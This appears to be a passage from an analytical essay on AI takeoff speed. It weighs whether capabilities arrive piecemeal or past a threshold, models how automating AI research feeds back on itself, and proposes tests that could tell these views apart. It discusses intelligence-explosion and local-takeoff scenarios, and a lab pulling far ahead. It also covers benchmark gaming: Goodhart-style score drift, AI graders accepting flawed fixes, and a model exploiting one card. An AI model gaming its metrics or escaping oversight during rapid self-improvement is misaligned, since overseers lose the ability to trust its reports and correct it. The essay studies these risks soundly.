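ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on two setups at several levels of reasoning effort. On the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves its private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long. At the lowest setting that used reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one. At the highest, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. Extra reasoning made almost no difference when the model had a better memory, so much of the reasoning on the standard setup probably went into working out the same game again.

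When OpenAI gave the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same kind of help with memory on the easier public games, its score rose from 13.3% to only 38.3%. The later success needed both a better model and a better memory, as we would expect if success requires several separate abilities at once.

But the same model scored far higher with other software. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. With this scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. Its weights hadn't changed, so by July it apparently had most of the separate skills but lacked a method for combining them.

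Public games are weak evidence, because a designer can study them and build the answers into the scaffold. In an earlier trial, a hand-made scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. Tufa Labs, which won one of ARC Prize's milestone prizes with a fairly small open model, found that hand-made tools hurt performance. It credited its gains to better base models and the ability to handle images.

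GPT-6 Astra may have learned to do for itself what the scaffold made older models do. ARC Prize found that the model wrote down objects, rules and plans in a compact notation it had invented. Step-by-step reasoning developed similarly, starting as a prompting technique and later becoming part of how developers trained models. If this is right, a good part of the September jump came from adding one missing component, an organising habit that improved performance on many games at once. People had already identified that component and built it outside the model.

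### Thresholds behind a smooth average

A smooth average, however, doesn't rule out sudden gains. A score of 50% could mean that a model half understands every game, or that it fully understands half of them. ARC Prize found a "binary-like" pattern, in which a model that grasps a game's rules usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even in games it could solve. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

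Each game may therefore have its own small threshold, which averaging over all 55 games hides, much as a smooth error curve can hide Michaud's quanta.

An average score can hide a large gain in one ability if few of the tests depend on that ability. Suppose an index combines 200 tests, and only six require an agent to keep working toward a goal for several weeks. Every earlier model failed those six. A new model passes them all and scores the same as its predecessor on the rest. The index rises by only three points, which looks like a routine upgrade, even though the new model can run a project that its predecessor would have failed to sustain past the first week.

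## Why skills can accumulate piecemeal and takeoff still be fast

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It could last only a few years, or less, even if AI has to gain every skill separately, because it can gain them in quick succession.

A takeoff is *fast* if it takes little calendar time, *discontinuous* if it breaks from the earlier trend, and *local* if one project pulls away from the rest of the world. A change can be fast without being discontinuous, as with firearms. It can also be discontinuous and local without being fast. For example, a town that spends ten years building its first bridge gets a sudden drop in travel times when the bridge opens, and its neighbours don't.

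The piecemeal view bears mainly on the last two properties. If competence is a sum of many skills, one more skill shouldn't shift the trend much, and no project is likely to find most of the improvements first. But the view doesn't limit how many improvements the world can make in a year. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete used to double every seven months and has more recently doubled about every four. Without any sudden jump, task length would grow about threefold in a year at the earlier rate and about eightfold at the more recent one.

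### Fast growth without a runaway project

Hanson rejects a local explosion but still expects the world economy to grow extremely fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, an essay that disputes his views, quotes his forecast that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy will probably enter a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which it may double every few months or faster. It now doubles about every fifteen years, or grows by just under 5% a year. If it doubled every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year. Hanson thinks AI is the most likely cause, and that another acceleration might follow a year or two later.

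Hanson bases this on earlier changes in the growth rate, such as those brought by farming and industry. The essay objects that nobody has explained when this kind of extrapolation is allowed. To predict what a 100-megaton bomb would do to New York, we would work out the physics and ignore the history of economic growth. Hanson replied that his critic had offered no other basis for estimating rates. With so few past transitions, I wouldn't put much weight on his dates, but his position is at least consistent.

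For a local explosion to happen, a project would have to do more than grow fast. Hanson points out that it would also have to keep its key innovation from everyone else while it grew, and manage an organisation that was suddenly enormous. The essay answers that a superintelligence could build its own economy and would find coordination easy. As a commenter noted, this answer assumes the explosion has already happened, so it can't explain why the owners failed to notice or control its early stages.

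Christiano's definition of a "slow" takeoff shows how misleading the word can be. *Arguments about fast takeoff* calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, about four times the present rate. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano expected this kind of takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody would build a slightly worse AI first, and it would already transform the world. One heading in the essay, which Yudkowsky and Christiano later discussed, is "Slower takeoff means faster progress". If AI improves gradually, its large effects begin earlier, so the world changes more before superintelligence than it would if superintelligence arrived suddenly.

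Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, unless developers slow down. The economy is nowhere near doubling in four years, so such a takeoff might well count as fast by the 2018 definition. That could be so even if AI's abilities had improved without a jump, because economic output can lag far behind them.

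### Drexler's recursion

Drexler explained how separate skills could speed up their own accumulation:

1. AI research consists of tasks, such as cleaning data, writing code and checking results.
2. AI can automate tasks one by one, including these.
3. Each task that AI takes over speeds up the development of better AI, which can then take over more of the tasks.

No system in this loop has to rewrite itself. One program might clean data and another might look for bugs. Even if neither could do the other's job, together they would speed up work on the next version of each. Drexler calls the improvement "asymptotically recursive", meaning that people's share of the work shrinks towards zero but may never reach it. He argues that any technique that would let an agent improve itself could speed up ordinary research first. He also thinks people could guide and monitor the process without slowing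 it much, since they wouldn't have to take part in every step.

The third step is where the speed comes from, and its effect depends heavily on how much of the work is left for people. Suppose AI does a share f of research work 100 times faster than people, and people do the rest at their old speed, with no two parts happening at once. The total speedup is

1/((1 − f) + f/100)

| Share of the work AI does | Time for a 100-day project | Speedup |
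|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 days | 1 |
| 50% | 50.5 days | 2 |
| 90% | 10.9 days | 9 |
| 99% | 2 days | 50 |
| 100% | 1 day | 100 |

Every extra tenth of the work that AI takes over saves 9.9 days. The first tenth only shortens the project from 100 days to 90.1, while the last shortens it from 10.9 days to one. Equal steps in automation therefore have a larger effect the later they come, much as the last few skills mattered most in the model where every task needed ten.

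Feedback makes the final rise in research speed even steeper. Suppose that automating each tenth of the work takes a year of research at the original speed. Without feedback, automating all of it takes ten years. If faster research also speeds up the remaining automation, it takes about five and a half. The first half of the work takes four years to automate, the second half takes about eighteen months, and the last tenth takes 40 days. During those eighteen months, research goes from 2 to 100 times its original speed, although all ten steps were the same size and none was a breakthrough.

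Assuming equal steps favors the case for a fast takeoff, because developers will probably automate the easy tasks first. If each tenth takes twice as much research as the one before, every step takes longer than the last despite the feedback. So the loop produces a fast takeoff only if the remaining tasks don't get harder too quickly.

The formula can also underestimate the speedup, because people whose tasks have been automated can help with the remaining work. If AI takes over half the work and this doubles the number of people available for the other half, they might finish it in 25 days, and the speedup would be about 4 instead of 2.

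### Waiting for experiments

Research teams spend some of their time waiting, sometimes weeks for a training run to finish, and cleverer researchers don't make the chips run faster. If a 100-day project includes 30 days of waiting and AI does the other 70 days' work 100 times faster, the project still takes 30.7 days. The speedup is about 3.3 times, and it would still be about 3.3 if AI did the work instantly.

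A shortage of computing power is hard to work around when each experiment depends on the result of the last and only large experiments are informative. It matters less when researchers can learn the same thing from a smaller run, catch a bug before a run starts, or rewrite the training code so that the same chips do more. Better researchers can do all of these, so the shortage may slow progress without setting a fixed limit on it.

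Estimates of the effect differ widely. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that speeding up research labour about fivefold would double the pace of overall AI progress, and puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's model at around eightfold. Anthropic's estimate implied a figure of about fortyfold, which Redwood Research finds very hard to believe. If every fivefold increase in the speed of labour doubled the pace of progress, a fortyfold increase would make progress about five times as fast.

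### How much research AI does now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and messages. Claude investigated how much of each kind of task AI was doing, and a separate Claude model graded the answers on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

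An increase from 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but its size depends partly on the threshold used. A task counts as led by AI once people only have to supervise, so AI could have improved gradually at many tasks and crossed that threshold on all of them at about the same time. Claude was also estimating its own contribution. Even if the estimate is right, the formula gives a speedup of only about 1.35x when AI does 26% of the work.

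The measured acceleration seems to be larger than the formula's figure. Staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, mainly by helping researchers rather than working alone. That may be why the formula's figure is too low, since the formula counts only the work that AI takes over and not its help with other work.

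The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of doing the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. In May, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking how much AI might speed up research before automating all of it. In the table, research is already nine times faster when people still do a tenth of the work, which supports that criticism.

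OpenAI's agents show what might be left for people to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but it expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity because research has many possible bottlenecks. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports on OpenAI's follow-up in November. Without help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

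Choosing what to try next is another skill that people might have to keep supplying. In an Anthropic experiment that The Next Web describes, Claude matched researchers' judgement about the next step at difficult points 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Claude seems to be improving steadily at this skill, and Drexler's argument depends on such improvement.

### Patel's forecast and Erdil's

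Patel changed his mind about timing partly because he came to see AI research as unusually well suited to current AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he argues that mathematicians mostly want proofs for the understanding they bring, while AI labs mostly want methods that work. Trying thousands of ideas is therefore worth more in AI research than in mathematics. One researcher told him that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining already published ideas.

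Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which were about six years apart. In the formula, a sixfold speedup requires AI to do about 84% of the work at 100 times human speed, with no long waits for experiments.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says there isn't enough evidence that better AI could keep speeding up research with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who took the other side, gives over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

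Erdil doubts a scenario he described as roughly ten years of progress in six months. For that 20-fold speedup, human work and waiting could together make up only about 4% of the original research time. But his own forecast isn't slow by ordinary standards. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the feedback loop and the chips, and either could hold his view whether skills were separate or shared.

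### How far one laboratory could get ahead

Fast progress weakens the piecemeal case against a local takeoff. Suppose two laboratories gain the same skills in the same order, six months apart. At today's speed, the second is six months of progress behind. If research at the first is now ten times faster, the second is behind by what would take five years at today's speed, even though it will reach the same point in six months. The first laboratory can therefore gain a large lead without any discovery the second lacks, because it was six months ahead when progress was fast.

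Hanson can reply that feedback works outside the leading project too. A laboratory that sells its tools helps its rivals, and one that keeps them to itself gives up revenue it could have spent on growing. So far, several companies seem to be accelerating together, though they keep some advances to themselves. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers.

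### The Goodhart Singularity

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed argues against expecting automated research to bring superintelligence in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues that if an AI improved itself in isolation, its scores would keep rising while its abilities outside the laboratory fell further behind them.

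Reed's main premise is that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data for it. Programmers have left a vast record of their work, but for most other jobs there is only advice and commentary. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary without any games. He thinks more efficient learning won't help when the relevant data doesn't exist, and simulations won't help either, because some of the data only exists once real customers, voters or enemies react. He gives the example of his own plans for the board game Twilight Imperium, which he prepares carefully but which tend to fail within minutes of play against other people.

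Reed also cites a software repair test in which the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that AI graders accepted. If scores can mislead in programming, where checking is relatively easy, an isolated laboratory would have little chance of knowing whether its next model was better at diplomacy.

The premise about practice is somewhat too strong. Training on puzzles improved a model's maths, and Moonshot's model kept most of its gain in hacking without the hacking material. But in both cases the skills were closely related, and success was easy to check.

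Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that better learning methods are useful far beyond the problems that inspired them. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also generates images well. They first developed reasoning models on school maths and simple code. Patel suggests measuring general progress by how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or by whether one trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. A study he commissioned found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

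This is a good answer for skills that people have already written a lot about. It is weaker for the skills Reed has in mind, because there is no record of them to filter. The video game test also has a problem, since GPT-6.2 Astra mastered unfamiliar games but sold nothing to real customers.

Automated researchers could still work directly on the skills that lag behind. Reed describes a company whose engineers each spend about a week building a training environment to fix one failure in a model. At 100 times the speed, a 40-hour week becomes 24 minutes. But someone or something still has to test whether the fix works, which can mean waiting for real-world results. If waiting takes up half the time needed to build a skill, as it might for running a restaurant, automation can at most double the pace. If it takes up only 1%, as it might for some kinds of programming, doing the rest 100 times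 faster can raise the pace about fiftyfold. Faster research would then widen the gap Kapoor and colleagues see between checkable and open-ended work, at least for a while.

Companies can gain skills faster by practising in many places at once. A thousand restaurants produce much more evidence in a month than one does, although results that take a month to appear still take a month. Reed expects AI companies to do something like this, perhaps taking over one industry after another, and he doubts that the world will look remotely normal in fifty years.

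How long that takes depends largely on how much practice a system needs. A new waiter learns most of the job in a few weeks, without having to practice in thousands of restaurants. If automated research produced an AI that learned as efficiently, it would still have to learn outside the laboratory, as Reed says, but it might not need long there. Reed doubts that a laboratory could develop such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. His argument for a slow takeoff depends more on that doubt than on skills being separate.

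## Observations that would tell the positions apart

An observation helps decide between two views only if it is much more likely under one than the other. By that standard, much of the popular evidence is weak. A smooth average can hide sudden gains in single skills, because each skill is a small part of the total. A jump on a task that needs many skills can happen when the last weak skill improves, even if no skill affects any other. Correlated scores could come from one shared ability or from companies working on all the skills at once.

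Suppose a researcher considers a threshold and separate skills equally likely. She thinks a jump on a certain hard test has a probability of 0.8 if there is a threshold and 0.6 if skills are separate. If she sees the jump, she should multiply her odds by the ratio of the two:

1/1 × 0.8/0.6 = 4/3

Her odds move from even to 4 to 3 in favor of a threshold, or a 57% chance. She would need eight jumps like this to reach 10 to 1, and they would have to be independent, which jumps on similar tests rarely are. Seeing no jump would move her further from even odds, to 2 to 1 against a threshold, because that result has a probability of 0.2 if there is a threshold and 0.4 if there isn't. A single result with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 would take her from even odds to 8 to 1 in favor of a threshold.

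Five tests might produce equally decisive results. The table shows what each view predicts, including the view that skills share machinery but improve gradually.

| Test | Separate skills | Shared abilities, gradual growth | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a subject out of training | Almost no skill until someone trains it | Some skill, growing with the model | Little skill, then a jump in many withheld subjects |
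| Use general scores to predict an unusual test | Poor predictions | Good predictions | Good predictions for models past the threshold |
| Track the cost of each new skill | About the same each time | Falls steadily | Falls sharply for most skills at once |
| Record when lagging skills reach human level | Years apart | Somewhat closer together | Within months of one another |
| Replace only the orchestrator | Gains on some kinds of task | Moderate gains on most | Large gains on most |

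### Keeping a subject out of training

Developers would remove everything about one subject from the training data, train a model as usual, and compare it with an ordinary model of the same size.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a program to replace medical words in web text with a placeholder, then trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights on the result. The largest one predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. It did little better than guessing on two medical exams, but its scores in biology and other subjects hardly fell. The gap in predicting medical text between these models and ordinary ones also widened as the models got bigger. If bigger models could work out medicine from everything else they knew, we might expect it to narrow.

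The main confound is that medical exams test a lot of facts, such as which drug treats which infection, that even a brilliant person wouldn't know without reading about medicine. These models were also tiny by current standards, so someone who expects a threshold can say they were far below it.

Programming is a fairer test, because a model can learn some of it from examples. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained language models only on text from before 1931. They showed each model a few Python functions and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. The models did far worse than matching models trained on the modern web, but they slowly improved with size. Their correct programs were all either one line long or small changes to an example. One model was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote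 the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. It had probably learned about undoing an operation from text other than code, which is slight evidence for shared machinery.

Leaks are another problem. The largest of these models had learned about the United Nations, which was founded in 1945. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking historical models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, including many after their cutoff dates. Even a small leak can matter. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents.

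Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose a much harder version. A committee would choose a past scientific breakthrough and test whether an AI system could make it, given everything people knew beforehand but nothing later. Success would be strong evidence of general ability, but failure would be only weak evidence against it, since nearly every scientist of the time failed too.

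A university can afford to train small models for this test, but only the big laboratories can leave a subject out of a leading model's training. Moonshot partly did this with hacking, and most of the improvement remained. A laboratory learns the result after paying for the training run but before releasing the model, so it can still act on it.

### A test nobody prepared for

Epoch AI suggested testing whether models' general scores predict how well they do at a very unusual task. The models should have been released around the same time, since Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

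Epoch AI has since built a test around Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. A model plays repeatedly and takes notes, and only its last few games count. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that leading models were no better after 30 games than at the start. Newer models beat older ones only because they played better from their first game. An experienced player's advice helped them complete just 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives. Epoch AI concluded that AI still depended heavily on what its training had covered.

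Two months later, GPT-6 Astra's score rose sharply. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the model had worked out how to exploit a card that avoids many of the game's difficulties. Earlier models had used the card without discovering its full potential. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning, not the discovery of "one weird trick". But the best human tester had used the same trick, and finding it could be a sign of the general ability the test is meant to measure.

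Models have also become better at learning from practice. In one version of the test, by October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games to learn from than with two. Other leading models gained two or three.

Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) tests whether models can find the best move in 100 positions from a secret variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that AI has improved at these puzzles, although developers probably didn't train on the game. This favours the view that skills draw on shared abilities, but the variant may not be very new to a model that knows the original. Epoch AI still considers it an open question why benchmark scores are correlated.

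The main confound is that outsiders don't know what the training data contained. A laboratory could search its own data for similar games and publish what it found. Without that information, a good score could mean either that the model has a general ability or that it was trained on many similar games.

### The cost of the next skill

For this test, researchers would choose a series of skills that a model lacks, set a standard for each, and record how many examples and how much computing power the model needs to reach it.

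Suppose the first skill takes 1,000 examples to learn. If skills are separate and about equally hard, the twentieth also takes about 1,000. If each skill reduces the number of examples needed for the next by 10%, the twentieth takes about 135. If there is a threshold, the number might stay near 1,000 for the first twelve skills and then drop to 20 for the rest. So a steady fall is evidence of shared machinery, but only a sharp drop across many skills would be evidence of a threshold.

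*EdgeBench*, by the AI research group ByteDance Seed, part of the company that created TikTok, comes close to this test, but it measures how fast models learn while they work, not the cost of training them. It used 18 tasks on which successive models started with similar scores and gave each model two hours to improve. Among models released between September 2025 and May 2026, learning speed nearly doubled every three months. At that rate, it would increase about sixfold in eight months.

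However, a newer model may take more actions in two hours, or know more about how people usually solve such tasks. Counting attempts instead of hours would remove the first problem. ARC Prize similarly counts moves in its unfamiliar games. With the better memory setup, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level, on average, than the typical person who completed it. But that run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game across 55 games, while human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried. AI can therefore need less experience than a person and still cost far more, so researchers should record both.

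Anyone with access to a model can measure how fast it learns from a new task, but only the laboratories know what each skill cost to train, and they have commercial reasons not to publish those figures. The figures would be useful because a sudden fall in the cost of new skills could be one of the earliest warnings of a threshold, appearing while the model still lacked most of those skills.

### When the lagging skills arrive

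Researchers could list the skills at which AI is still behind humans, set a human standard for each, and record when AI reaches it. They would have to write the list in advance, because it's easy to find a few skills afterward that happened to improve together.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, sorts benchmarks into four broad skills and places groups of people on the same scales. Every model since 2023 has scored above the human experts in scientific knowledge, mainly because the tests reward breadth of recall. The best models reached the level of a skilled generalist on agentic tasks around August 2026, and AI is forecast to match experts on abstract puzzles in spring 2027. Expert-level scores in scientific knowledge and in puzzles would then come about four years apart, which looks much more like AI gaining skills separately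 than crossing a single threshold.

These dates are rough. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker have a score, and four of the ten runs of the statistical model gave dates that differed by months or years. The forecast was also made just before GPT-6 Astra's large improvement on ARC-AGI-3, so AI may master puzzles sooner than it predicts.

The biggest confound is how companies release models. If separate teams spend a year improving different skills and the company releases all their work in one model, the skills seem to arrive together. The choice of human standard also matters, since AI may match an average adult years before it matches an expert.

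Anyone can keep such a list, but it gives little warning. If the remaining skills do reach human level together, people will find out only when it happens. Even a long record of skills arriving years apart wouldn't rule out a threshold, because AI may still lack the part needed to cross it.

### A new orchestrator for the same agents

The last test replaces only the orchestrator and keeps the agents, their tools and their computing budget the same. It should cover many kinds of task, including some that none of the agents can do alone.

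The closest published result is probably from Lattimer and colleagues, who more than doubled a model's success rate by organising copies of it in phases, but only in mathematics. In September 2026, Epoch AI added a version of its board game test in which a head agent can direct up to four others. Comparing such a team with the same model playing alone would show how much organisation helps in a second field, provided that both had the same computing budget.

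The main confound is that a new orchestrator often changes something besides coordination. If it runs on a stronger model, it may solve the hard parts itself. It may also give the agents a better memory, and OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* shows how much that alone can raise a score. A researcher might then credit coordination for an improvement that came from memory.

Outside researchers can run this test with rented models, but only on orchestrators that already exist. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an automated process might introduce a better orchestrator into a network of agents. If nobody tested it first, the network could become much more capable without warning.

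### What advocates say would change their minds

In 2017, Hanson answered Yudkowsky's argument that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for a sudden takeoff. A reader asked what evidence would convince Hanson, or anyone who agreed with him, that such a takeoff would happen. Another reader, who leaned towards Hanson, suggested a fairly confident scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and long-run data showing that AI systems become more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson replied that this seemed a reasonable statement of the most relevant evidence.

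There is still no such consensus about the brain. Language models have partly met the condition on complexity, because the range of tasks they can do has grown enormously while most have kept the same basic kind of network. But developers have surrounded that network with huge data-processing systems, hundreds of kinds of training task and elaborate scaffolds. Whether AI has become more complex depends on whether those additions count, and the 2017 exchange didn't settle that.

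A year earlier, in a passage quoted in *Secret sauce for intelligence*, Hanson had challenged his critics to provide more precise evidence by collecting a formal dataset of software projects and innovations. He wanted them to show that a group of AI programs stood out from other software in scope, generality and the lumpiness of their gains. Such data could also help estimate the chance that one small team would end up with much of the world's AI capability.

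AI Impacts says what would make most of the arguments it considers for a jump more convincing. It would find the argument from a single simple algorithm compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple for an invention, and if very simple inventions turned out to cause jumps often. It would also reconsider if people's abilities covered a very narrow range in some respect that matters almost everywhere, since AI could then quickly go from worse than nearly everyone to better than nearly everyone.

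AI Impacts would also expect more jumps if recent AI progress had included at least one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is an obvious candidate, since ARC Prize calls the model "a noticeable step-function change". The best score on the standard setup rose by 7.3 percentage points in the four months to July, then by another 55 points by September. At the earlier rate, the 55-point gain would have taken about two and a half years, or only about four months if progress is measured by odds. Both figures are far below the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts treats as rare, and the test was only six months old, so there was little earlier trend to compare the gain with.

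People who expect a threshold have offered fewer conditions of this kind. One participant in a discussion of Drexler's services had trouble deriving near-term predictions from Yudkowsky's view, because it mostly describes where AI will end up. But a reader of Hanson's 2017 reply would count it as evidence against a sudden takeoff if researchers worked hard on networks that rewrite their own weights and design, and performance didn't improve much.
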